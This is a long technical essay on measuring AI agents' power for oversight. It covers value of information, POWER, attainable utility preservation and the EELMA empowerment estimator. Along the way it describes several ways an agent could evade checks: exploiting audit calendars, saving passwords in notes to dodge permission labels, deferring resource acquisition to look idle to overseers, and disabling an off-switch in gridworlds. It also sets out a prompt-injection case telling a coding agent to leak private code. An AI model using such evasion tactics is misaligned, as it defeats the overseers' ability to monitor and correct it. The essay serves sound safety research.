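There are exceptions even when the knowledge is secret. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would choose if given no evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. The person can expect to win the dollar by choosing naturally. If somebody secretly gives them a note that names the correct box with 90 percent reliability, following it lowers their expected winnings to 90 cents, so they would do better not to read it. Their own inclination was a more reliable guide. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025)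 lists act-state independence among the conditions of Good's theorem, which means that the agent's actions must not alter the relative probabilities of the states it is uncertain about.

In games, the effect of information can also depend on how much of it a player has. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which a player benefits from a little information about a rival's move. But once information is cheap enough, the rival switches to a safer strategy and the informed player does worse. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which everyone benefits from more information.

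Lehrer and Rosenberg note that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player is never worse off in equilibrium for receiving more information. This applies to the game between the auditor and the embezzler. If the auditor decides by tossing a coin, the embezzler escapes half the time. An embezzler who can see the result of the toss escapes every time, and one whose signal is right 80 percent of the time escapes 80 percent of the time. An agent with access to the audit calendar could therefore evade random checks without any new permission to move money.

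### Why POWER misses what an agent learns

POWER does not measure this kind of gain because it assumes optimal play in a known environment. Suppose the agent must open one of the two doors at the next step and then stays forever in one of two states, with the prize or without it. The states have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. Wherever the prize is, the agent can reach either state by following the right policy, so POWER is 2/3, as on the free computer. Learning where the prize is does not change this value, because the optimal policy for each goal already opens the right door.

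POWER requires only that a successful strategy exists. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) uses a stricter definition, on which a group has the power to achieve something only if it has a strategy, knows that it has one, and knows what the strategy is. In the paper's example, after an intelligence report, the British know that they have a way to save a convoy, but not what it is. Similarly, an agent without information knows that opening one of the two doors will win the prize, but does not know which.

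A modeler can close this gap by defining value over the agent's beliefs. Each state in the model is then a probability distribution over the situations the agent might be in, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each observation. The agent can base its actions only on what it has observed. Without a signal, either door leads to each final state with probability 1/2, so the agent's expected reward is the average of the two rewards, and belief-based POWER is 1/2. If a signal is right with probability *q*, the agent reaches the state it prefers with that probability, and belief-based POWER is 2*q*/3 + (1 − *q*)/3 = (1 + *q*)/3.

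| How often the signal is right | Winning probabilities the agent can produce | POWER | Belief-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.5 only | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 60 percent | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.533 |
| 80 percent | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 100 percent | 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Turner and colleagues leave partially observable environments to future work. The belief-based version measures what the agent expects to achieve, which may differ from what it would achieve. For example, an agent that is certain the prize is on the left when it is on the right has a belief-based score of 2/3, but it would always end up in the state it likes less, for an average reward of 1/3.

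The other repair uses the version of POWER based on the policies the agent knows. This version measures what those policies achieve in the actual environment, so the mistaken agent scores 1/3. An agent that picks a door at random scores 1/2, and its score rises to 2/3 once it learns where the prize is.

Luck can still pass for knowledge in this version, just as Kenny's coin toss sometimes produced the correct spelling of "seize". Suppose an uninformed agent always opens the left door for goals that favor the prize and the right door for all others. If the prize happens to be on the left, the agent scores 2/3. An evaluator can detect this luck by moving the prize between trials. The lucky agent's score then averages 1/2, while an agent that learns the location each time still scores 2/3. The same method could work for a language-model agent, because the evaluator needs to observe only its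 performance, not its beliefs.

### What a language-model agent has read

A language-model agent starts with general knowledge from training. While it works, it also has a context, the text it can use directly, which includes its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its tool calls. Some agents also save notes to read in later sessions. Any of this text might contain a password, the address of an unprotected server, or the fact that a certain manager approves any request that arrives late on a Friday.

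Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, observe that information an agent has read stays in its context after its permission to read it ends. They propose lending permissions to agents for limited periods at a price, with a separate rule for the information that remains. The rule labels permissions that involve untrusted input, sensitive data, or the ability to send information out or make external changes. The labels stay with a session after the permissions expire, and no session may combine all three.

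They illustrate the rule with a short simulation, using parameters chosen for the purpose. A coding agent reads a public message containing a hidden instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gains permission to read eight private repositories, and the system withdraws all eight permissions shortly after minute 110. At minute 125, the agent asks to submit code to a public repository. The system refuses because the session still carries the sensitive-data label, although a check of the agent's current permissions would show no access to private code.

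The rule works only if the operator discards the session's context, memory and caches when the session ends. Otherwise, an agent could save a password in its notes and use it in a new session that does not carry the label. The labels can't follow data that the agent passes to an unrelated party. They also don't measure how useful the information is, since a customer's address and an administrator's password may both count as sensitive data. The rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception or a trusted process cleans the code first.

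An operator that cannot be sure an agent has lost some information may be able to make that information useless, for example by changing a password or setting a new audit schedule. This is harder when the information is about how a manager behaves, or about a flaw in software that many firms use.

### Why the amount of information is a poor measure

A penalty that treats information as another holding, and counts the files or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) an agent has read, would not measure how much power the information gives it. A password may take up only a few tokens but might open every account in the firm. A million lines of logs may take up tens of millions of tokens, yet they add nothing to the agent's power if nothing in them could change what it does. An agent penalized per token would reduce its penalty most by skipping the logs and the instruction manuals,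 and could still read the password.

Bits are a better measure of information than tokens, but they do not measure its value either. Bertschinger and colleagues quantify information as mutual information, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about something relevant, and treat its value as a separate quantity. If a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, an agent needs one bit to be certain where it is. A signal that is right 60 percent of the time carries only about 0.03 bits but provides 20 percent of the gain in winning probability that certainty would. A signal that is right 80 percent of the time carries about 0.28 bits and provides 60 percent. If the prize is already 90 percent likely to be behind the left door, the 80 percent signal still carries about 0.1 bits but does not help the agent win.

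The value of a piece of information also depends on what else the agent knows. Suppose an agent has one attempt to enter a random four-digit code. Learning the last two digits raises its chance of success from 1/10,000 to 1/100, a gain of about 0.01. If it already knows the first two, learning the last two raises its chance from 1/100 to 1, a gain of 0.99. Scoring each half on its own and adding the scores would therefore greatly understate the value of knowing both.

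*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proposes valuing a set of stored observations by how much they would raise the expected value of the agent's best action, given what the agent already knows. A second copy of a password would therefore have no value if the agent could already see the first.

This measure applies to one goal at a time, but an overseer could extend it by giving the same wide range of tasks to two copies of an agent, one with its saved notes and one without. The overseer could then estimate how much the notes add to the agent's power from the difference in how many tasks the copies complete. However, the test would miss a password to a system that none of the tasks involved, so the overseer should also search the notes for passwords and check what each one opens.

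## Delayed accumulation and penalties that look ahead

An agent can also reduce a penalty on its holdings by acquiring resources later. The penalty applies at every step, so an agent that holds nothing until it needs the resources avoids most of it, even if it ends up with just as much. A penalty on changes in what the agent could achieve gives it much less reason to wait, but is harder to calculate and can discourage useful work.

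### The reward for waiting

Suppose a task requires ten servers at step 20 and at no other time. An agent that acquires them at step 1 holds them for 20 steps, for a total of 200 unit-steps. An agent that waits until step 20 uses only 10 unit-steps.

| When the agent acquires the servers | Most servers held at once | Unit-steps | Penalty at *λ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at step 1 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
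| One every two steps, from step 1 | 10 | 110 | 5.5 |
| All at step 11 | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| All at step 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

The agent has the same peak holdings and does the same work in every row, but waiting until the end cuts the penalty by 95 percent. Unlike reserving servers from a provider, waiting requires no contract or fee. An evaluation that stopped at step 15 would record zero holdings for the agent in the last row.

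Most users would want an agent to buy servers only when it needs them, so the penalty does some good here. But it can mislead an overseer who treats 19 steps of empty accounts as evidence that the agent could not have obtained ten servers at step 5.

Waiting is less attractive if the agent might fail to get the servers in time. Suppose the task is worth 20 points, and at each step the agent can make one free attempt to get all ten servers, which succeeds half the time. With no penalty, the agent should start trying at step 1. At *λ* = 0.05, it should start at step 16, which leaves five attempts and a 3 percent chance of failure. Succeeding at step 15 would earn it 17 points (20 minus a penalty of 3), while waiting until step 16 has an expected value of about 17.4. Doubling *λ* to 0.1 delays the start by only one step, to step 17.

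### Holding less while using as much

Many tasks use resources continuously, and there the agent has to choose how often to restock. Inventory managers have a standard formula for this choice. Suppose an agent uses *D* units a day, each order has a fixed cost of *K*, and holding one unit for a day costs *h*. If the agent orders *Q* units whenever it runs out, it places *D*/*Q* orders a day and holds *Q*/2 units on average. Its daily cost is therefore *DK*/*Q* + *hQ*/2. The first term falls as orders get larger and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

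*Q* = √(2*DK*/*h*)

Quadrupling *h* therefore halves the order size and the average stock, but *D* stays the same. For an agent that uses 100 compute credits a day, with a cost of 2 points per order, the figures are:

| Holding cost *h* | Order size | Average stock | Orders per day | Credits used per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.16 | 50 | 25 | 2 | 100 | 8 |
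| 0.64 | 25 | 12.5 | 4 | 100 | 16 |

A designer who looked only at the average stock would conclude that the agent in the last row had a quarter of the resources of the agent in the first row, even though both agents spent the same number of credits.

A high enough penalty reduces use, because the agent stops working once the daily cost exceeds what the work is worth. If the work is worth 10 points a day, that happens when *h* passes 0.25. Below that level, raising *h* changes only how often the agent restocks.

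Reducing *K*, the points lost on each order, also reduces the best order size. If *K* falls from 2 points to 0.02, the best order size at *h* = 0.04 falls from 100 credits to 10. A software agent can place an order in seconds, so it may hold very little even under a small penalty.

### Banks on reporting dates

Banks provide well-measured evidence of this kind of timing. International rules set a minimum leverage ratio (a bank's capital divided by its total exposures), and many banks have calculated it from their positions on the last day of each quarter. A bank can look smaller on that day by cutting back on repo (short-term borrowing secured by bonds or other securities), a practice regulators call window dressing.

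In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Bassi, Behn and colleagues used European Central Bank data to study transactions by 36 large euro area banks between September 2016 and June 2021. The banks reduced the repo on their balance sheets by about 12.5 percent (66 billion euros) before the end of a quarter and by up to 25 percent (132 billion euros) before the end of a year.

The timing of these cuts is good evidence that banks were aiming at the reporting date. They began cutting two-week contracts ten or eleven trading days before that date and one-week contracts five or six days before it, but cut overnight contracts only in the last two days. In each case, they started around when new contracts would still be open on the reporting date. Banks with lower leverage ratios, which had more reason to look smaller, also made larger cuts.

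The reductions were temporary. In *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, published by Germany's central bank, Pliszka and Schlam found that the banks that regulators consider most important to the global financial system cut their exposures about twice as much at year-end as other large banks did, and also increased them more strongly at the start of the new year. These banks had evidently kept their capacity to take on the exposures after the reporting date.

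Regulation does not explain all of this behavior. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) attributes about half of the year-end fall in one large class of derivatives to the rules that set extra capital requirements for the most important banks. In the United States, *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market* (Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues, 2025) finds that some dealers still cut back at quarter-ends, but cautions that window dressing appears to predate the leverage rule and that it also occurs at the end of many months.

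One remedy is to calculate the ratio from an average over the quarter. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2018*, repo borrowing fluctuated less among British and American banks, which used averages, than among banks that reported quarter-end figures.

A penalty on held resources that applies at every step already works like a penalty on average holdings over time. It would penalize an agent that gave up its servers the day before an audit and took them back the day after. But it would do little about an agent that acquired servers only when it needed them, because waiting also lowers the average.

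### Penalizing changes in attainable value

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalizes an agent for changing what it could achieve. The designer picks one or more auxiliary goals, which are reward functions separate from the agent's task. For a single auxiliary goal, the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is:

|*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, ∅)|

In reinforcement learning, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for the auxiliary goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, so *Q*(*s*, ∅) is the most it could expect if it did nothing for one step and then pursued the goal. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a gain and a loss of the same size draw the same penalty.

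With several auxiliary goals, the designer adds up the differences and divides them by the sum of the *Q*(*s*, ∅) values. Without this division, the penalty would depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The agent's reward is then:

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × (sum of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, ∅)|) / (sum of *Q*(*s*, ∅))

Here *λ* is the penalty for a change as large as everything the agent could achieve after first doing nothing. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

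To see how AUP registers a new option, suppose a purchasing agent has 2,000 dollars in cash and no credit line. The designer picks five auxiliary goals, each giving a reward of 1 for buying a particular item. The items cost 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 dollars. Taking the goals one at a time, the agent could achieve the first two, and a credit line of 10,000 dollars would let it achieve two more.

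| Action | Cash afterward | Goals within reach after the action | Goals within reach after doing nothing | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Open the credit line | 2,000 | 4 | 2 | *λ* |
| Close the line later | 2,000 | 2 | 4 | *λ*/2 |
| Spend 1,500 dollars on the user's order instead | 500 | 0 | 2 | *λ* |

Opening the line leaves the agent's cash unchanged, so a penalty on cash would not change either. AUP penalizes the agent as soon as it opens the line, even if it never draws on it. This result depends on the choice of goals. If every item had cost less than 2,000 dollars, opening the line would not have affected the penalty.

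AUP takes the absolute difference for each goal before adding the differences, so a fall in one ability does not cancel a rise in another. It can therefore penalize an action that opens one option and closes another, even if the agent's average attainable value stays the same.

The agent also gains much less by waiting. AUP applies a penalty when an action changes the agent's ability, and adds nothing for each step the agent keeps that ability. If the agent opens the credit line at step 20 instead of step 1, the penalty is still *λ* before discounting, which reduces it by about 17 percent at *γ* = 0.99. In the server example, waiting the same number of steps reduced the stock-based penalty by 95 percent.

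But closing the credit line incurs a penalty of *λ*/2, so AUP discourages the agent from giving it up. A stock-based penalty handles idle resources better because it gives the agent a reason to release them as soon as it can.

### The original tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five small gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. At each step, the agent could move one square in any of four directions or do nothing. Each world tested for one kind of bad behavior, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. The researchers compared AUP with altered versions of AUP, a standard agent with no penalty, and relative reachability, which penalizes only lost options.

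| Agent | Leaves the crate retrievable | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch working | Does not undo its own rescue of a vase | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP with look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP comparing one step only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
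| AUP penalizing only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the full version, which also looked ahead several steps, passed all five tests. This suggests that the details of the penalty matter as much as the general idea. By default, the full version used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, so nobody had specified that crates or people mattered.

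Krakovna and colleagues found some of the same differences in their own gridworlds. When they measured the penalty against a situation in which the agent had never acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off-switch, while agents penalized for change in either direction left it alone.

These results showed that the method could work in principle, but the worlds were tiny and the agents that looked ahead had perfect models of them. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later used AUP in larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. With only one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

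### Effects that arrive later

The version of AUP that compared only one step failed the off-switch test because *Q*(*s*, ∅) is the value of idling for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well as possible. In a simplified version of the test, the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and its one auxiliary goal is to stay on. It can stay on forever whether it disables the switch now or at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. At the discount rate of 0.996 used in the experiments, a comparison with being shut down would have given a penalty of 250.

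Delayed accumulation causes the same problem. Suppose an agent orders ten servers at step 1 and they start running at step 20. The auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the servers run, and *γ* is 0.99. Ordering now makes the goal worth about 82.6 points. Doing nothing now and ordering at step 2 makes it worth about 81.8. The one-step penalty is the difference, about 0.8, even though the order will have a much larger effect on what the agent can do at step 20.

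An inaction rollout fixes this by making the comparison several steps later. It simulates one future in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and another in which it does nothing from the start. The penalty compares what the agent could achieve at the end of each. In the server example, an agent that placed the order has ten running servers at step 20, worth 100 points for the auxiliary goal. An agent that did nothing still has to place the order and wait, so the goal is worth only 82.6 points. The penalty rises from 0.8 to 17.4.

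The rollout has to be long enough to include the servers' arrival. If it stopped earlier, at step 10, the penalty would be about 7.8 and would reflect only the shorter wait. Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing the two futures at a single later step misses any effects after that step. They compare the futures at every later step and take a weighted average, with less weight on steps further away.

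Rollouts also need a policy for the simulated agent to follow. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that an agent that does nothing after its first action cannot finish what it started. If the action is a jump, the rollout leaves out any preparation for landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead, which would detect a plan to build up resources over several actions. For a language-model agent, either kind of rollout would need a simulator to predict how websites, suppliers and colleagues would respond, and small errors would accumulate over a long rollout.

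### What to compare with

AUP needs a baseline, the situation with which it compares the agent's actions. Researchers have mainly considered three:

| Baseline | Comparison | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when the agent started | The agent has a reason to prevent changes made by other people |
| Inaction | How things would be if the agent had never acted | The agent has a reason to undo useful work |
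| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent may have no reason to clean up after itself |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with the inaction baseline by rewarding an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. To avoid further penalty, the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

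The stepwise baseline avoids this by penalizing the rescue only once. But Lindner and colleagues describe a case where the designer wants the agent to undo an earlier action. An agent sent shopping opens the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterward does not remove that penalty. Similarly, an agent that opens a credit line for one purchase cannot remove the penalty by closing the line when the purchase is complete. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a baseline that lets agents clean up without encouraging them to undo their work.

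Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if an agent runs a firm's payroll and nobody gets paid when it does nothing, the baseline already includes a missed payday, so an action that causes one may look harmless.

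### When useful work raises attainable value

AUP penalizes an agent for opening a credit line or collecting offers even when the user has asked it to. It also penalizes the agent for spending 1,500 dollars on the user's order, because the agent can no longer afford the auxiliary purchases.

The task reward has to outweigh the penalty in such cases. Suppose opening a credit line is worth 1 point when the user requests it, but 0.3 points when it is merely convenient for the agent. Any *λ* between 0.3 and 1 allows the requested line and prevents the other. If the values were reversed, no *λ* could do this.

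Finishing a task can itself cause a large change. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the episode ended when the agent reached its goal, and it could then achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing was therefore the full *λ*. Since finishing earned a reward of 1, agents with *λ* above 1 never finished. Designers often start with a high *λ* and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can fail, because a single reduction may move the agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

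They also argue that a penalty on the size of a change can encourage the wrong change. In their example, an agent runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it produces. It may choose a reaction that makes a small amount of toxic waste over one that makes a large amount of harmless waste. A designer could avoid this by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect which changes matter, but would then have to specify much of what the penalty was supposed to let them leave unspecified.

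A penalty on the agent's own attainable value can also miss ability that resides in a system outside the agent.

Turner has since come to doubt this work's assumption that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. If the assumption is wrong, training with an AUP penalty might produce an agent that avoids gaining power in familiar situations but has no general aim to avoid it.

This doubt matters less when a designer uses the penalty to choose among actions that a trained agent proposes, because the penalty then applies whatever the agent's goals are. But the designer still needs to estimate attainable values for every proposed action, and nobody can calculate them exactly for a language-model agent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* instead uses scores from overseers, which are easier to obtain but measure power only if the overseers assess it when scoring.

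## Estimating an agent's influence from its transcripts

Operators can easily collect a language-model agent's transcripts, which record what it observed and did. A method called EELMA uses them to estimate how much the agent's actions affect what happens later. This is the influence the agent exerts, which may be much less than the influence it could exert.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

In information theory, a channel turns inputs into outputs, perhaps with noise. How much information gets through depends partly on how the sender chooses inputs, since someone who always sends the same message conveys nothing. The channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, in bits, under the best rule for choosing inputs.

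Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later observes:

empowerment(*s*) = the maximum over *p* of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *A* is its action or sequence of actions, *S*′ is the state it observes afterward, and *p* gives the probability of each action. *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. To motivate the measure, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment* that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, because they would be better prepared.

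If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent with eight actions that each lead to a different outcome has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. Noise reduces empowerment. If an agent has two actions that each produce the intended result 80 percent of the time, its empowerment is about 0.28 bits instead of 1. If the outcome is random regardless of which of the eight actions the agent takes, its empowerment is zero, however many outcomes there are.

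Empowerment does not depend on what the agent chooses to do, so an unused credit line raises it if the agent could spend the money within the period considered.

### The influence an agent exerts

Calculating capacity requires knowing what every possible action would do, but transcripts cover only the actions the agent took. Myers, Ellis and colleagues met this problem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), when they trained assistants to increase a person's influence over events. They dropped the maximum from the capacity formula and calculated the mutual information under the policies in use, which they called effective empowerment.

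The two measures can differ greatly in a single state. Suppose again that an agent has eight actions, each leading to a different outcome:

| How the agent chooses | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 3 | 0 |
| One action 90 percent of the time, the other seven equally often | 3 | 0.75 |
| Two actions equally often | 3 | 1 |
| All eight actions equally often | 3 | 3 |

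The agent has the same options in every row. In the first row, anyone who knows the state can already predict the outcome, so learning the action adds no information, and the agent scores the same as one with only one option. Effective empowerment therefore misses options that the agent never uses, and it measures how much the agent exercises its power more than how much power it has.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) notes that recent work does not always distinguish the two measures. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that researchers would ideally measure what the agent can actually do, rather than what the environment allows or what the agent believes possible. That measure is close to the version of POWER based on the policies an agent knows.

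A purposeful agent may also score low because its goal fully determines its actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies an agent that pursues each of its possible goals without randomness. Once an observer knows the goal, the agent's actions carry no further information, however much they change the world. If the observer does not know which of *N* equally likely goals the agent has, the actions can carry at most log₂ *N* bits.

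An evaluator's choice of tasks therefore affects the score. In the eight-outcome state, an agent that reliably completes its tasks scores 1 bit if the evaluator divides assignments equally between two tasks that require different outcomes, and 3 bits if it divides them equally among eight. If the evaluator assigns only refund requests to an agent with administrator rights, most of what the agent could do with those rights will not affect its score.

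Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the difference between capacity and realized influence the capacity margin. An overseer looking for latent power would want to know this margin, but cannot determine it from transcripts alone. In 50,000 randomly generated states, with eight actions and five outcomes, realized influence averaged 85 percent of capacity. But among the 50 states in each environment, the state with the most capacity also had the most realized influence only 58 percent of the time. The researchers caution that these environments favor agreement between the two measures, because every outcome is a goal that the agent might pursue.

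### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Empowerment and POWER both measure what an agent could do, but empowerment doesn't take goals into account. Turner and colleagues describe cases where the two measures give different results because of this.

Empowerment requires a choice of how many steps to look ahead, and its value may not converge as that number grows. Suppose an agent at a desk can walk to either of two rooms, but must return to the desk at the next step. Its empowerment is 1 bit for an odd number of steps, because it could end in either room, and zero for an even number, because it always ends at the desk. POWER does converge as the agent becomes more patient. With independent uniform rewards, its limit here is 7/12, the same as for the limited computer.

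The usual definition of empowerment also considers only where the agent ends up. Suppose an agent chooses one of two warehouses for the first week and then one of two carriers to keep permanently. In the first version, each warehouse works with only one carrier. In the second, either warehouse works with both. Empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both versions, because the agent can always reach exactly two states. But only the second version always lets the agent combine the better warehouse with the better carrier. POWER at *γ* = 0.9 is about 0.651 in the first version and 0.667 in the second.

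Turner and colleagues suggest that counting whole sequences of states might fix this. The first version allows two sequences and the second allows four, so their empowerment would be 1 bit and 2 bits respectively.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that counting sequences can reward influence that serves no goal. In their example, a robot decides which parts of an interface respond to a person who has one of four goals. If the robot blocks the goals, the person can still flip one of seven switches, or do nothing, at each of three steps. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits, although the person can't achieve any goal. If the robot freezes the switches instead, the person can achieve any of the four goals, but only 13 sequences, or about 3.7 bits, are possible.

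POWER gives the better result here only if the designer leaves the switches out of the goals. Otherwise, it would count the switches' positions, just as it counts the sheep-counting states of Dreamland.

### How EELMA works

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) introduced EELMA in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, an International Conference on Machine Learning paper. The work began in the MATS research program. According to the program's project page, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, the aim was to measure the power of language-model agents because of concern about power-seeking. The published paper mainly presents empowerment as a measure of general capability.

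The method samples sets of three from transcripts of an agent attempting many tasks. Each set contains an observation, the action the agent took next, and an observation from a later step. The method picks the later step at random, with nearer steps more likely.

A pretrained language model then turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network compresses this to 32 numbers. This step matters because a program that counted exact strings would treat "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states, even though they describe the same one.

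EELMA next trains two scoring functions by contrastive learning. Each function learns to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other transcripts. One function uses only the current observation, and the other also uses the action. After training, each score approximates the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the later observation given the function's inputs divided by the overall probability of that observation.

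The last step is to subtract the first score from the second. How common the observation is overall cancels out, which leaves:

log [*P*(later observation | current observation, action) / *P*(later observation | current observation)]

The estimate of effective empowerment is the average over all the samples. In the eight-outcome state, if the agent uses all eight actions equally often, each outcome has a probability of 1/8 given the state alone and 1 given the action. The ratio is 8, and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. If the agent always takes the same action, both probabilities are 1 and the result is zero.

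The cancellation is only approximate because finite batches and imperfect training leave an error term in each score, so EELMA sometimes gives negative estimates, although true effective empowerment is never negative. Its estimates are more useful for comparing actions or agents than as exact amounts.

### Tests against exact values

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in two text-based games small enough for them to calculate effective empowerment directly by counting. In one, the agent moved around a grid containing boxes, and in the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved disks of different sizes between three rods. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counted values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that both put the states in the same order.

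The estimates also changed in sensible ways. An agent enclosed by fixed boxes scored very low because it could only move back and forth between two squares. It scored higher when it had an open route, and higher still when it could move the boxes.

EELMA's results on reworded observations were mixed. When another language model described the same states in varied language, EELMA's average errors were 0.05 bits in the grid and 0.13 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for counting exact strings. But in another comparison on reworded Tower of Hanoi states, EELMA's average estimate was 0.025 bits, while the true average was 0.295. The method may therefore miss most of an agent's influence when small differences in wording describe important differences in state.

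Asking a language model to estimate empowerment directly worked much worse. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high, even with the definition and statistics about each state.

These tests support EELMA as an estimate of effective empowerment, but not of capacity. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, the agent's average score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules of the games had not changed, so the agent had the same moves available but used them less effectively.

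### Results on simulated websites

The researchers then applied EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites modeled on real ones. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B in four domains: GitLab, Reddit, Shopping, and Shopping Admin (the management side of an online store). They compared estimated empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for tasks that take more steps.

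The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94 in GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, but there was no clear relationship in Shopping. Song and colleagues suggest that agents in Shopping could reach the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices, so greater influence over the site did not help.

The strong correlations come from only four models in each domain. Pooled across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39. That was still higher than the correlations for simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were (0.09) or how varied the pages it visited were (0.16).

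Discounting also hides a difference that matters to an overseer, because an agent that completes more tasks can score lower if it takes more steps. On the Reddit tasks, o3 succeeded in 17 percent of runs and GPT-4o in 14 percent, but o3 needed about 20 steps for a successful run, compared with 14 for GPT-4o. As a result, o3's estimated empowerment was only 0.39 bits, while GPT-4o's was 0.71.

Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment sets a minimum on average reward over many goals, if the goals are spread evenly over states, every state is reachable, the agent favors actions with higher expected reward, and the horizon is long enough. Under these assumptions, a high score implies a certain level of ability, but an agent with a low score may still be capable.

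### The login experiment

Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA could identify when an agent gained access to more of its environment. The agent normally starts the Shopping Admin tasks logged in, but the researchers removed the automatic login. The agent then had to find a page containing the username and password and enter them before it could start its task. The benchmark gave no reward for logging in.

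GPT-4o, with memory of its previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

The researchers then compared EELMA's estimates for valid and invalid entries. When they averaged the entries within each run first, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094, a statistically significant difference. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 and −0.112 bits, also a significant difference. For usernames, the gap of 0.204 bits was not significant (*p* = 0.32).

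The averages over individual entries help to explain why:

| Entry | Number of entries | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

Song and colleagues suggest that passwords matter more because the agent types the username first, and a valid username is useless if the password is wrong. The figures don't fit this explanation very well, since valid usernames scored higher than valid passwords. A simpler explanation is that the agent entered only 22 invalid usernames, too few for a reliable comparison.

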